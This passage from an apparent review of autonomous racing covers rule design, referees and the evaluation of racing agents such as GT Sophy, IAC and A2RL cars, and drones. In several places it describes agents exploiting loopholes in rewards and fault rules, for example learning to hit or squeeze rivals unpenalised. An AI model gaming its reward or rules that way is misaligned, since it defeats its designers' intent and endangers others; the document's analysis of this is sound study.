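Here p is a car's progress in metres, and V is 1 if the defender broke a rule and 0 otherwise. The attacker also loses a small amount for inconsistent choices, which discourages random lane changes.

### Why the attacker must count on the rule

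Huang and colleagues ran six-second simulations from 50 random starting positions on a straight and 50 in a corner. In their main examples, the attacker's top speed was 12 metres per second and the defender's was 10. They varied whether each car planned with the rules. An attacker that plans with a rule expects the defender to lose 15 points for breaking it, and a defender that plans with the rule does lose those points. On the straight, the attacker's average lead at the end, in metres, was:

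| Rules in force | Neither car plans with them | Both do | Only the attacker does | Only the defender does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-motion | −2.10 | +4.27 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| Enough-space | −2.10 | +1.46 | −2.10 | −0.52 |
| Both | −2.10 | +4.78 | −2.10 | −0.52 |

An attacker that starts 2.5 metres behind and is 2 metres per second faster would finish 9.5 metres ahead if nobody got in its way. Without the rules, it finished behind because the defender could always move across again. When both cars planned with the one-motion rule, the defender used its one block, the attacker changed lane, and the defender had to let it pass. In the corner, the attacker likewise finished 2.50 metres ahead when both cars planned with the one-motion rule, and 1.96 metres behind otherwise.

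The one-motion rule did not help an attacker that planned without it. Such an attacker predicts that the defender will block every move, so it finds no advantage in changing lane and stays behind. The rule restrains the defender only when the attacker moves again after being blocked once, and this attacker never makes that second move.

The enough-space rule can help an attacker that didn't plan with it. An attacker that holds its lane near the edge may already meet the rule's conditions, and then the defender can't legally close the gap. This is why attackers that planned without the rule finished only 0.52 metres behind on average.

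When only the attacker planned with the one-motion rule, the defender's violation rate on the straight was 94%. Huang and colleagues define this rate as a share of frames, but every value they report is a multiple of 2%, as it would be if the rate were a share of 50 runs. The attacker gained nothing from the violations because the simulation had no referee to penalise them.

When the defender ignored the one-motion rule, the attacker finished 2.10 metres behind whether or not it had tried to pass. In this simulation, an attacker should therefore always assume that the defender will obey the rule, because it gains 6.37 metres on average if it is right and loses nothing if it is wrong. But a wrong assumption is harmless only because the planner never lets the cars touch. On a real track, pulling out beside a driver who keeps swerving could cause a crash.

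### A second block costs 15 points

Huang and colleagues' planner deducts 15 points from the defender's score for a trajectory that fails the fairness tests, but does not forbid it. Contact was likewise penalised rather than forbidden for GT Sophy. In these simulations the penalty was large enough that defenders that planned with it had a violation rate of zero in every test. On the straight, illegal blocking turned a deficit of 4.27 metres into a lead of 2.10, but that gain of 6.37 metres is worth only roughly 6 points to the defender.

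The same penalty could fail if an illegal block were worth more to the defender. An attacker that was 5 metres per second faster could gain 30 metres in six seconds, so stopping it might be worth more than 15 points. Planning further ahead would also raise the value of blocking illegally.

The penalty doesn't grow with the number of offences either. V is still 1 after a third or fourth block, so a defender that has already broken the rule can keep blocking without further penalty. When both rules are in force, breaking both carries the same 15-point penalty as breaking one.

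### Constraints, budgets and rankings

When a rule is a hard constraint, the planner rejects any plan that breaks it, no matter how much position the plan would gain. Huang and colleagues make the minimum distance between cars a hard constraint, as is the limit on lane changes in the kart planner.

A hard constraint can leave the planner with no legal option. If a rival swerves to within 1.7 metres, every trajectory breaks the 1.8-metre limit, and the planner needs a prewritten fallback. The limit also allows some collisions because it applies to the distance between the cars' centres. At 1.8 metres, two cars of that width can just fit side by side, but racing cars are longer than they are wide, so a following car could satisfy the constraint while overlapping the car in front.

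Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected number of violations stays below a limit, such as one illegal block in a hundred races. A common method subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each violation. During training, it raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers λ while the agent is below the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty. However, the limit applies only on average, so the agent can save its violations for the moments when they gain most. It can also exploit any bad behaviour that the count misses.

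Formula 1 has a similar allowance for human drivers who leave the track. During a race, a driver normally collects three strikes before receiving a warning flag or a penalty. A driver could try to use those strikes where they save the most time, so the FIA lets stewards immediately penalise drivers who leave the track intentionally.

Designers can also rank the rules. The planner might first keep only the plans that avoid a collision, then those that stay on the track, then those that obey the one-motion rule, and finally choose the fastest plan left. If it can't satisfy every rule, it breaks the least important ones first. Formula 1 ranks two of its rules this way, since a driver who leaves the track to avoid a collision doesn't receive a strike.

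Ranking works only if a reasonable number of plans can pass the top tests. For example, a planner could require the chance of contact to stay below 1%. If it instead had to minimize that chance before considering anything else, it would never overtake and would behave like the GT Sophy agent that pulled over and waited for everyone to pass.

### Racing to the apex

Formula 1 has tried a position test on human drivers. Under its guidelines, whether a driver is owed room in a corner depends mainly on where the cars are at the apex, the innermost point of a car's path through the corner. In the FIA's 2026 text, an attacker on the inside must have its front axle at least level with the defender's mirror before and at the apex. An attacker on the outside must have its front axle ahead of the defender's at the apex. In both cases, the attacker must also be in control and able to stay within the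 track limits.

If the attacker meets these conditions, the defender becomes responsible for avoiding a collision. This differs from the kart rule, which always puts more of the responsibility on the kart behind.

In 2024, an attacker on the outside had to be at least level with the defender at the apex and stay level to the exit, according to The Race's *How little-known new overtaking rules are affecting F1*. The wording has since changed, and the FIA's 2025 guidelines already included today's test.

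The position test for an attacker on the outside has a loophole, because the conditions about control and track limits apply only to the attacker. A defender can therefore win the right to the corner by braking so late that it reaches the apex first, even if it's then travelling too fast to stay on the track.

Critics accused Max Verstappen of doing this at the 2024 United States Grand Prix in Austin. Lando Norris tried to pass him around the outside of Turn 12, both cars ran off the track, and Norris rejoined ahead. In the ruling quoted by PlanetF1's *Explained*, the stewards found that Norris had not been level at the apex and had lost the "right" to the corner. They gave him a five-second penalty, which dropped him off the podium.

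Motor Sport's *Red Bull plays to (inconsistent) F1 rules* (2024) argues that Verstappen was going too fast to stay on the track but met the stewards' criterion by reaching the apex first. Autosport's *How Austin exposed the flaws in F1’s driving standards guidelines* describes a clear incentive to brake late. It also argues that George Russell would have avoided his penalty for forcing another car wide at the same corner if he had released the brakes earlier and focused on reaching the apex first.

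It is unclear from Verstappen's comments whether he did this deliberately. In Formula 1's *‘I just follow the rules’* (2024), he said, "I just implement the rules and play with them," but he was defending the ban on overtaking outside the white line, not explaining where he had braked.

The guidelines already included the current provision that a defender who keeps a place by leaving the track should generally give it back. Autosport asked whether Norris would have done better to abandon the pass and stay on the track, since Verstappen might then have had to let him through. The outcome therefore depended on which test the stewards applied first, and a planner with both rules would need an explicit order for applying them.

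Small measurement errors also matter. Oscar Piastri, whom the stewards had penalised at the same corner in the sprint race, told Autosport that 10 or 20 centimetres could decide whether a driver had the right to space. At 100 km/h, a car covers 20 centimetres in about seven milliseconds.

Complaints continued in 2025. *FIA meets F1 drivers over controversial driving guidelines* (Karpov, 2025) reports one criticism, that the text encouraged drivers to "race to the apex" simply to meet its conditions. The test could also assign blame when drivers thought no one was at fault. At Monza, Carlos Sainz got far enough ahead on the outside to earn room, then turned in while Oliver Bearman was still on the inside, and the cars touched. The stewards penalised Bearman because the guidelines gave Sainz the corner, but most drivers considered it a racing incident, according to The Race's *In detail*.

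The FIA (2025) replied that three seasons of data showed more consistent decisions. Both sides could be right, because an exact test helps stewards reach the same verdict in similar cases and also gives every driver the same target.

The 2026 revision left the position tests unchanged but gave stewards more to consider, including whether either driver released the brakes to gain priority, which was not on the 2025 list. Under the revised text, the apex can vary with the driver's line, and a locked wheel doesn't necessarily mean the driver has lost control. The locked-wheel change followed a ten-second penalty for Piastri in Brazil, where, as *FIA reveals tweaks to F1 2026 driver guidelines after Qatar meeting* recounts, the stewards had treated his locked wheel as a sign of an overambitious move. The FIA is also investing in human judgement and plans to begin recruiting full-time stewards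 in 2027, according to Formula 1's *FIA to introduce full-time stewards in F1 from 2027* (2026).

A planner that used only the apex test would probably exploit it more thoroughly than any driver, because it would search for the latest braking point that still put the car's axle ahead. An engineer could prevent this by also requiring the defender to stay on the track, which is easy to check because the planner has already computed the defender's trajectory. The stewards' question about the brakes is harder to express as a test on a trajectory because it concerns the driver's purpose. But an engineer can rerun a planner without the apex test, which nobody can do with a human driver, and if the car then brakes earlier, the test was the reason it had braked so late.

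### Beyond two simulated cars

Huang and colleagues' rules need one attacker and one defender, but a car in a pack is often both. Pulling out to pass the car ahead may also put it in front of a car behind, and the Block function can't distinguish an attack from a block. With eight cars, a planner would have to apply the tests to 28 pairs. Formula 1's stewards had the same problem assigning roles in Mexico. Suttill (2026) reports in *F1's attempt to prevent a repeat of Mexico Turn 1 antics* that they decided to treat every car as both attacking and defending in the opening corners, and that this also applied to the first lap after a safety car or a stoppage.

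The tests also become coarser as speed increases. The kart planner issues a new plan once a second, in which time a kart travels up to 15 metres, the distance between two of the planner's checkpoints. A car at 300 km/h would travel 83 metres. Huang and colleagues compute positions every 0.4 seconds, or every 4.8 metres at the attacker's top speed. At 300 km/h, the positions would be 33 metres apart, and a defender could begin to swerve between them without the test detecting it until the next step.

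Both methods also rely on unusually good information about the opponent. The karts receive their opponent's exact position and speed. Huang and colleagues' planner also computes the opponent's best trajectory, on the assumption that the opponent's top speed and objective are known. Neither group reports races against people or on a physical track. Plain self-play failed to prepare GT Sophy for humans who brake early for a corner, and a planner that assumes its opponent drives as well as possible would also fail to predict this.

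## Rules and referees in driverless racing series

Organisers of races with real driverless cars can't count on the exact knowledge of opponents that Huang and colleagues' planner assumes. Most have simplified the race until a few numbers could define each car's duties, instead of translating the human rulebook.

### From a race to a passing contest

The Indy Autonomous Challenge aimed to stage the world's first high-speed, head-to-head race between several autonomous cars. More than 30 university teams took part. *Competitive Driving of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a paper by one of them, reports that the preliminary race in simulation achieved its goals. The real event at the Indianapolis Motor Speedway in October 2021 did not, as the cars lapped alone and avoided simple obstacles instead of racing each other. The winner was the car with the highest average speed over two consecutive laps,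 according to *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023), another team's paper.

A car alone on the track needs almost no rules of conduct. But some teams' cars had already passed each other in tests before October, an organiser recalls in Robotics 24/7's *Indy Autonomous Challenge at CES 2022 Revs Up for Head-to-Head Race*. The teams and organisers agreed that they could show more, so for the next event, at the Las Vegas Motor Speedway in January 2022, they chose a format between a time trial and a race. Two cars at a time took turns as attacker and defender at increasing speeds.

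### One round at Las Vegas

The rules for this contest are in the Indy Autonomous Challenge's *Autonomous Challenge @ CES*. After at least three warm-up laps, a round goes as follows:

1. Race control, the officials who run the event, sends each car a digital flag with its role. The defender moves to the inside half of the track and holds a set speed, which is 80 mph (129 km/h) in the first round. The attacker closes the gap.
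2. The attacker stays at least 30 metres behind while the two cars' lines cross, or at least two metres away if they don't.
3. Race control sends a "waving green flag", which permits a pass in the next passing zone.
4. Inside the zone, the attacker overtakes on the outside and opens a 30-metre lead.
5. The attacker "closes the door" by moving completely across the centreline to the inside. The pass is now complete.
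6. Race control swaps the roles, and the other car makes its attempt at the same speed.

If both cars succeed, they start another round at a higher speed. If only one succeeds, it wins the match. If both fail, the match is a tie and the team with the better qualifying time advances.

These rules avoid most of the questions that human stewards find difficult. The defender may not leave its half of the track, so nobody has to judge whether it swerved abnormally. The attacker may move inside only once its lead reaches the distance that the rules require between cars on the same line, which removes the question of whether it cut in too early. The attacker is also primarily responsible for keeping that distance.

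The remaining contest is mostly about speed. In rounds below 130 mph (209 km/h), the passing zone starts and ends at points about 800 metres apart in a straight line, based on the published coordinates. An attacker that enters the zone 30 metres behind the defender must gain about 65 metres, including a car length, so its average speed must be roughly 9% higher than the defender's. At 130 mph and above, the zone covers the full lap.

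Even so, the defender may vary its speed by 5% either way. In a round at 125 mph (201 km/h), an attacker needs to average about 219 km/h if the defender keeps exactly to the set speed, and about 230 km/h if the defender drives 5% faster. A top-seeded team that has just failed its own attempt would advance if its rival failed too, so it would gain from defending at the top of the tolerance. A tighter tolerance would reduce this advantage but penalise cars whose speed control was merely imprecise.

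The organisers left the rest to human judges, with the race director and stewards deciding on violations and penalties. When a crash disabled only one car, the other advanced to the next round unless the race director found it at fault and disqualified it. Without that exception, an agent could have won a match by disabling its opponent.

Teams could also adjust their car's target speed from the pits while it was attacking, so humans had some control over how hard it pushed. By the time of *HALO* (2025), a paper on safety systems for these cars, teams could not send active control commands during a race.

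The organisers gradually relaxed other restrictions too. *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024), by a team that took part in the first two seasons, describes a version in which the attacker had two laps to pass. It lists later events in Texas and Las Vegas with "relaxed racing lines". The programme for January 2025, published by Robotics & Automation News (2024), kept time trials and a passing competition but added an exhibition race between several cars.

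### Right of way in Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) gave the cars more freedom from the start. It supplies every team with the same car, a modified single-seater from Japan's Super Formula series, so the teams compete only on software. Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues describe the first event in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026). Their team from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) won the event, which was held at Abu Dhabi's Yas Marina Circuit in April 2024.

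Eight teams entered. The event consisted of a time trial, an attack-and-defend contest between pairs of cars, and a four-car final with seven laps of free racing. In attack-and-defend, each pair raced twice, swapping starting order for the second race, and the car that started behind had to overtake and finish first. This resembles the Las Vegas format, but here the overtaking rules did not confine the defender to one half of the track.

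The leading car had the right of way and could follow its own racing line until the car behind began an overtaking attempt. An attempt began when the car behind crossed set thresholds for its distance from the leader and its offset to one side. From then on, the leader had to leave enough space for the other car if that space existed when the attempt began, but it did not have to open a gap.

The enough-space rule in Huang and colleagues' planner protects an attacker in a similar way, but only if the attacker is faster than the defender and close to the edge of the track. The A2RL rule depends on how much room there was when the overtaking attempt began, so a car has to recognise that moment and remember the gap. Two cars with slightly different estimates of each other's position could disagree about whether an attempt had started, and so about who had to give way.

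The rule also helped TUM's software predict what other cars would do. The software normally predicted that an opponent would follow a typical racing line, shifted sideways to match the opponent's current position. Once a car had left that line to overtake or defend, the software predicted that an opponent in front would keep a constant distance from the edge of the track. It ignored cars behind unless they were close and far enough to one side to be attempting a pass. A rule of conduct can therefore make a race safer even if nobody is penalised for breaking it, as long as the other cars obey it.

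Commands from race control were simpler to follow. TUM's software turned each flag into instructions such as a maximum speed, a following distance, permission to overtake or a request to return to the pits. Its planner discarded any trajectory that exceeded the speed limit, but it weighed the risk of a collision against five other costs, so keeping a safe distance was not an absolute requirement.

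The 2025 season allowed up to six cars on the track. *Mission Performance* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2026) describes the flag commands from the viewpoint of Unimore, the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia team. One flag sends the cars out of the pits for slow laps, with the leader limited to 100 km/h. When the group has formed and the leader crosses the line, a green flag removes the speed limit and permits overtaking. After an incident, a yellow flag limits every car to 80 km/h. Teams may not send their own commands from the time the cars leave the pits until they return.

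A speed limit affects the racing even after it is lifted. Tyres cool at 80 km/h and lose grip, so a car that resumed its previous pace could slide off the track. Unimore's software limits the car's cornering and acceleration according to tyre temperature, and builds up speed again as the tyres warm.

TUM won the league's six-car race of 2025 at Yas Marina, which is flat and wide. For September 2026 the league chose a harder track, Imola in northern Italy, which is narrow and hilly and has fewer places to overtake. In *A2RL takes autonomous racing to the next level at Imola* (Wilde, 2026), the league's Alessandro Tucci says that TUM's car looks for the best line and repeats it, while Unimore's takes opportunities as they arise. Tucci was promoting the race, but the teams could hardly have differed in this way if the rules had confined their cars to assigned lanes and speeds.

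### An automated referee for drones

Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Strategizing at Speed*, went further than either series and replaced the human officials with software. They wanted to find out how deeply a racing drone should plan before acting. Drones of similar speed tend to stay in the order in which they started, so the researchers wrote rules that force them to fight for the lead:

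| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Roles | The drone behind is the attacker and the one in front is the defender. |
| Overtaking | A pass counts, and the roles switch, when the attacker is 0.75 metres ahead. |
| Collisions | The attacker must stay at least 0.35 metres from the defender. |
| Gates | Each drone must fly through every gate. |
| Track limits | Neither drone may stray more than 2 metres from the track. |
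| Speed | Each role has its own speed limit. |
| Length | A race lasts at most five laps. |
| Winner | The drone that has spent more time as defender wins. |

A drone that breaks a rule on collisions, gates, track limits or speed loses the race. The referee program decides when the race starts and ends, names the attacker, tells both drones which one it is, and disqualifies offenders. It receives only the drones' positions and velocities, not their plans, so it cannot take intention into account.

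In the faster of two settings, the attacker could fly at 3 metres per second and the defender at 2. A drone that takes the lead becomes the defender and has to slow down, which gives its rival a chance to retake the lead. Counting time in the lead removes the incentive to follow until the last lap and pass just before the finish.

The 0.75-metre margin stops the roles from switching back and forth when the drones are side by side, but it creates a loophole. With an advantage of 1 metre per second, an attacker needs three-quarters of a second to go from level to 0.75 metres ahead. Throughout that time it is in front but still counts as the attacker. If the drone it is passing steers into it, the attacker gets the blame. A defender can also move across an attacker's path any number of times, since these rules don't limit blocking.

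The drones in this study had little reason to exploit this. Their planners minimised an objective function based on following the track, smooth control, progress relative to the opponent, and penalties for speeding and, when attacking, for getting too close. Winning by the opponent's disqualification did not improve that objective. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to win under the referee's decisions would have a reason to learn to cause such collisions, much as early versions of GT Sophy learned to hit opponents in ways the fault rules missed.

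Papuc and colleagues compared a simple planner, which assumes the opponent will keep its current velocity, with a game-theoretic one, which works out both drones' best responses to each other. Each simulated comparison consisted of 120 races, 40 on each of three tracks. The drones flew every pair of starting positions twice, swapping places the second time. When the simulation paused while the planners computed, the game-theoretic planner won every race at both speed settings, and the simple planner never overtook it.

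When the simulation kept running during the computation, the game-theoretic planner still dominated in the slower setting but lost its advantage in the faster one. It took about 60 milliseconds on average to find a plan, but sometimes more than two seconds. At 3 metres per second, a drone covers 6 metres in two seconds, and the rules allow it to stray only 2 metres from the track. The simple planner lost more races by causing collisions.

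The researchers then trained a neural network to approximate the game-theoretic plans, which took it 3.5 milliseconds. In the faster setting, the network beat the game-theoretic planner, the simple planner and a version of the simple planner with better predictions, whether or not the simulation waited. Physical drones then flew eight indoor races for each comparison, and the results followed the same pattern. Eight races are too few to measure a small difference, but the network's advantage was large.

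Refereeing these races was much easier than it would be at a motor circuit, because a motion-capture system tracked the physical drones 100 times a second. A2RL has no sensors around its tracks, and Hoffmann and colleagues report that satellite positioning failed on several parts of Yas Marina. An automated referee there would have to rely on the competing cars' own estimates of their positions, which might be wrong during the incidents it had to judge.

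### What organisers settle in advance

The three sets of rules divide the decisions differently between organisers and agents:

| | Las Vegas passing contest, 2022 | A2RL, 2024 | Drone races, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Race control assigns them and swaps them after an attempt | They follow from the cars' positions, and a pass begins at set thresholds | Software assigns them and swaps them after a pass |
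| Room | The defender has the inside half of the track | The leader must leave any sufficient space that existed when the attempt began | The attacker must keep 0.35 m away |
| Right of way | The defender has it throughout | The leader has it until an attempt begins | The defender has it throughout |
| Speed | The defender's is fixed | Free, unless race control limits it | The attacker's limit is higher |
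| Left to the agents | How to carry out the pass | When and where to attack, and how to defend | When and where to attack, and whether to block |

Assigned roles simplify the rules because officials don't have to work out after an incident what each car was obliged to do. They also remove some of the skill. At Las Vegas, race control chose when each car would attack, so a clean pass demonstrated good perception and control at speed, but not the ability to tell a reasonable opportunity from a reckless one. A2RL tests more of that judgement, so its rule is harder to apply.

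All of these formats are hard to apply to a pack, where one car can be attacker and defender at once. Such a car can't hold a fixed speed on the inside while attempting a pass. A2RL's rule can apply to each pair of neighbouring cars separately, but a leader may then have to leave space for attackers on both sides.

### Crashes without foul play

Many of the best-documented failures in these series had little to do with aggression. In the 2024 attack-and-defend contest, TUM's car hit its opponent while trying to overtake. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that their software had predicted that the other car would head for the apex and had planned to follow it through the next two corners, but the other car braked earlier than predicted.

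Plain self-play had failed to expose GT Sophy to this same danger, which now involved real cars. TUM had tested its software in simulated races where every car ran a version of it. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this risked overfitting, even when they varied the settings, and suggest that teams share a simulator so that their agents can race each other. They also blame predicting only one trajectory for each opponent, which cannot represent uncertainty about whether that opponent will yield.

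A steward might still hold TUM's car responsible, because it ran into the car ahead. But a larger penalty for contact would not have corrected the prediction. It could only have made the car leave more room around every opponent, including those it predicted correctly.

Other failures did not involve misjudging an opponent. Unimore reports that its car was leading the 2024 final on the last lap when an electronic problem briefly blinded it, and the software set the target speed to zero as a precaution. The car finished third. The team had already lost a prize at Indianapolis because someone had programmed the wrong number of laps. After a collision in 2025, team principal Marko Bertogna said in Motor283's *a2rl season 2 tum vs unimore autonomous racing showdown* that even a human driver could not have avoided it, though he was not a neutral judge.

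At Imola on 5 September 2026, a similar stop put both leading cars out of the race. Five cars were due to race over 12 laps. According to EVs & Beyond's *Five cars, no drivers*, TUM's car returned to the pits with a technical fault before the rolling start. Unimore started first and led, with PoliMOVE close behind. Then a technical problem made Unimore stop abruptly on the circuit, and PoliMOVE hit it from behind.

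*Corrida autónoma A2RL em Imola termina com apenas 2 carros* (Martins, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation. In the Rivazza corners, Unimore's car lost the data from its radar and its lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It could no longer locate itself precisely enough to continue at speed, so it began a safety stop, braking at up to about 1 g. PoliMOVE's car, 1.5 seconds behind, detected the obstacle and started to avoid it, but did not have enough time or space. The account comes from a small motoring site, but it is consistent with the other reports and the 2024 failure.

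Only two of the five cars finished. Kinetiz, a team from the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, beat Constructor Racing by 10.963 seconds, according to NTU Singapore (2026), one of the winning team's partners. The results published by Autonomous Vehicle International still rank the other three cars, with PoliMOVE third, Unimore fourth and TUM fifth.

None of these reports mentions a finding of fault. PoliMOVE's third place makes a disqualification unlikely, although the officials could have given a lesser penalty. PoliMOVE could be blamed for hitting the car ahead, but Unimore had stopped in an unexpected place, because of a malfunction and not to gain an advantage.

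The gap alone does not explain the crash. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second stops without hitting the first as long as it starts braking within the time gap between them, here 1.5 seconds. These cars can also brake harder than 1 g, since Hoffmann and colleagues recorded about 2 g in 2024. PoliMOVE's car may have responded late because cars normally slow down for Rivazza, so the first moments of an emergency stop could look like ordinary braking. It may also have been using some of its grip to turn.

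A fixed safety distance like the 30 metres at Las Vegas would not have helped, because at 150 mph (241 km/h) that is a gap of only 0.45 seconds, and PoliMOVE was already 1.5 seconds behind. A yellow flag protects cars further back, but race control could hardly have noticed the stop and sent one in time for PoliMOVE. The league could require a car to move off the racing line before stopping, but a car that has lost track of its own position can't reliably do that.

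## Judging whether an agent raced fairly

Before any steward sees a racing agent, its designers have to decide whether it is fit to race. Its total reward isn't enough to decide this, because an agent can score well by exploiting a loophole in the reward function. Polyphony Digital's test drivers judged the racing itself, so they noticed the collisions that GT Sophy's early fault rules had missed.

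A separate judge stays useful only while nobody optimises the agent against it, and choosing between finished agents can have a similar effect to training against the judge. Suppose that a team saves 1,000 policies, and that ten of them have learned to squeeze rivals off the road without touching them. The team discards every policy with many collisions and keeps the 20 with the best race results. If squeezing rivals wins races, all ten could be among the 20. Half of the remaining policies would then use the trick, up from 1% of the original set, although the team never trained an agent on the collision count. Using several judges that miss different kinds of unfair driving therefore helps.

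### How Sony AI chose which GT Sophy would race

GT Sophy's skills varied from one saved version to the next, even late in training. Wurman and colleagues saved thousands of policies during their experiments and narrowed them down in five stages:

1. Each policy drove a race against other AI agents. The team kept those on the "Pareto frontier" for lap time, time off course and collisions. A policy is on the frontier if no other policy beats it on one measure while at least matching it on the rest.
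2. The remaining policies took an "n-athlon", a fixed set of tests covering lap speed and important skills such as starting and using the slipstream.
3. A committee of people studied the rankings, charts and videos, and picked a few policies that seemed the most competitive and the best behaved.
4. Each of these policies raced every other one several times, under the scoring system of the match against humans. The committee looked at the points and collisions and chose the policies most likely to win with few penalties.
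5. The finalists drove short races against Polyphony Digital's test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final decision.

The automated tests came first because no group of people could have raced against thousands of policies. However, this first stage could not remove aggressive agents by itself. Suppose policy A laps Sarthe in 194.0 seconds without a collision, B takes 193.5 seconds and has two collisions, and C takes 193.8 seconds and has five. The filter drops C because B is faster and has fewer collisions. But it would keep B even with 50 collisions, because no other policy is as fast. Sony AI left the committee to decide how many collisions to accept for a half-second gain.

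The first four stages also measured conduct mainly among AI agents, so the team had little warning of the bumping at the start of the Sarthe race when humans took part. The team relied on its test drivers' opinions to pick the gentler policy for the first 2,100 metres there, but GT Sophy still collided with a human in the first chicane.

Immediately after the October race, the same drivers ran a friendly rematch in which GT Sophy used the gentler policy throughout, and the results were similar. One race is weak evidence, but the more aggressive policy may not have helped much at Sarthe.

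### What automatic measures record

Researchers often judge sportsmanship by proxies, which are quantities that software can measure in its place. Two common ones are contact time, the total time that the agent's car spends touching other cars, and the time it spends off course. Neither corresponds closely to what a steward would decide:

| Incident | Contact time | Agent's time off course | Likely view of a steward |
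|---|---|---|---|
| The agent swerves repeatedly to block a rival, who brakes to avoid it | None | None | Agent at fault |
| The agent crowds a rival off the track without touching it | None | None | Agent at fault |
| The agent taps a rival, which spins | 0.1 s | None | Agent at fault |
| Two cars rub together through a corner and neither loses out | 1 s | None | No penalty |
| A rival runs into the back of the agent and pushes it off | 0.2 s | 3 s | Rival at fault |

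The three incidents in which the agent is at fault total 0.1 seconds of contact, while the two in which it isn't total 1.2 seconds. Adding the rival's time off course would catch the second incident, but it would also count every rival that ran wide through its own mistake. Wurman and colleagues' count of "questionable collisions" is closer to what stewards look for, but it includes only collisions, so it misses dangerous blocking when the rival avoids contact.

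Totals also depend on how long an agent spends in traffic. A fast agent might spend 60 seconds near other cars and touch them for 1.2 seconds, then drive off alone. A slower agent might spend 400 seconds in traffic and touch other cars for 2 seconds. The fast agent has the lower total, but it was in contact for 2% of its time in traffic, compared with 0.5% for the slower one.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving agents on ordinary roads, takes fault into account by counting only the collisions that the tested car caused. The car is at fault if it drives into a stationary car or one ahead of it, but not if it is stationary itself or another car hits it from behind. In most side-to-side contact, it is at fault only if it appears to be changing lane, meaning that it overlaps at least two lane lines and is drifting sideways by more than 0.3 metres relative to its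 heading. Any contact with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, counts against it.

These rules would need a lot of work to suit racing. A racetrack has no lanes, and a defender that braked hard on a straight to make its rival hit it would escape blame. Under them, PoliMOVE's car would be at fault for hitting Unimore's in the crash at Imola, regardless of why Unimore's car had stopped. Still, a crude fault rule does less harm in a final test than in a reward function, because the agent has not spent thousands of hours learning what the rule misses.

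### The champion's worst race as a limit

Lee and colleagues used both winning margin and a limit on contact to choose versions of their camera-based agent for Gran Turismo 7. The winning margin was the agent's distance ahead of the best opponent when it finished, or its distance behind if it lost. For each of three training runs, they considered only the saved versions with less contact time than a human champion's worst result, and picked the one with the largest winning margin. They then tested each chosen version in 500 four-lap races, with the agent starting last of 20 cars.

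The champion was Mikail Hizal, who has won several Gran Turismo world titles. The second human driver used for comparison was Rodney Meza, a Sony employee with more than 25 years' experience of the game. Both could practise as much as they liked before driving three trials on each track, and they restarted any trial in which they spun.

On the Tokyo Expressway, a tight course with no run-off areas, the agent won by a larger margin than the human drivers Hizal and Meza, and than a version of GT Sophy trained against the same built-in cars. At Spa, which is wider, it matched GT Sophy and beat both humans. At Sarthe, it beat Meza and most of Hizal's results, but made more contact than either Hizal or GT Sophy.

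Randomness at the first corner may explain some of the extra contact, but the limit also allowed it. If a champion has 0.5, 1 and 3 seconds of contact in three races, the limit is 3 seconds, so an agent that averages 2.9 seconds passes even though the champion averages 1.5. Picking the best of many saved versions makes this worse, because some versions will have met the limit through luck and will have more contact over 500 races.

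The comparison also concentrates on the middle half of each set of results. This is reasonable for speed, because a few unusual races can distort an average, but bad conduct may be rare and serious. If an agent drove cleanly in 80% of its races and wrecked a rival in the other 20%, the middle half of its contact times could include none of the wrecks. To judge fairness, a designer should look most closely at the races that such a summary leaves out.

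### From one sentence to a racing agent

Ma and colleagues automated more of the judging. In their system, language models write the reward functions and also compare the agents that result. The only description of the goal is "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each run of the system has four rounds, which work like this:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the goal and a list of the data available from the game. It describes a set of rewards and penalties in English, then writes them as code and gives each a weight. It does this ten times, producing ten reward functions.
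2. A filter keeps the five reward functions that agree best with the system's earlier judgements of agents.
3. The system trains an agent with each of the five, for about a fifth as long as a finished GT Sophy.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares the agents two at a time. Five agents make ten pairs. The model receives video and driving data in 15-second clips and describes what both agents did. A language model then reads all the descriptions and names the better agent, with no option to call a tie.
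5. A statistical model turns the ten verdicts into a ranking, and the top agent goes through.
6. A person watches that agent and writes a comment. The comment, the agent's reward function and a record of its training go back to the language model, which proposes changes for the next round.

After the last round, the researchers train agents from scratch with the winning reward function for the full 1,500 epochs of training. Training GT Sophy to completion takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so the shorter training in the earlier rounds saves a lot of time.

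The filter in step 2 contributed little. For each earlier pair of agents, it checks whether a new reward function would give the higher average reward to the agent that the system preferred. If the function agrees with P of the n stored verdicts, its score is

σ = (2P − n) / n

The score is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for a function that is right half the time, and −1 for complete disagreement. Ma and colleagues found that it predicted an agent's later success comfortably better than chance only when it was based on about 100 verdicts. A run produced ten verdicts per round, or 40 in all.

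The final agents drove four laps of Lake Maggiore from last place against 19 built-in cars. Their judge was a pair of limits on contact time and time off course. Ma and colleagues trained five GT Sophy agents and set each limit at the highest value that any of the five produced. If an agent exceeded a limit, they counted it as finishing last. They ran the complete system ten times, and repeated the experiment with two simpler versions:

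| | Ten reward functions per round, human comments | One reward function per round, human comments | Ten reward functions per round, language-model comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agents within both limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance to the first car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy's average distance to the first car was 318 metres, and a human expert's was 549 metres. The full system sometimes produced an agent that outperformed GT Sophy, but in fewer than a third of its runs.

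### Why human comments mattered

Replacing the human comments had a large effect. Across the two versions that tried ten reward functions per round, seven of the 20 final agents exceeded a limit, and all seven came from runs without human comments. If the source of the comments made no difference, this would happen by chance only about once in 650 experiments. The benefit of trying ten reward functions instead of one is much less certain. Both failures in that comparison came from the version with one function, but chance would produce that result 24% of the time.

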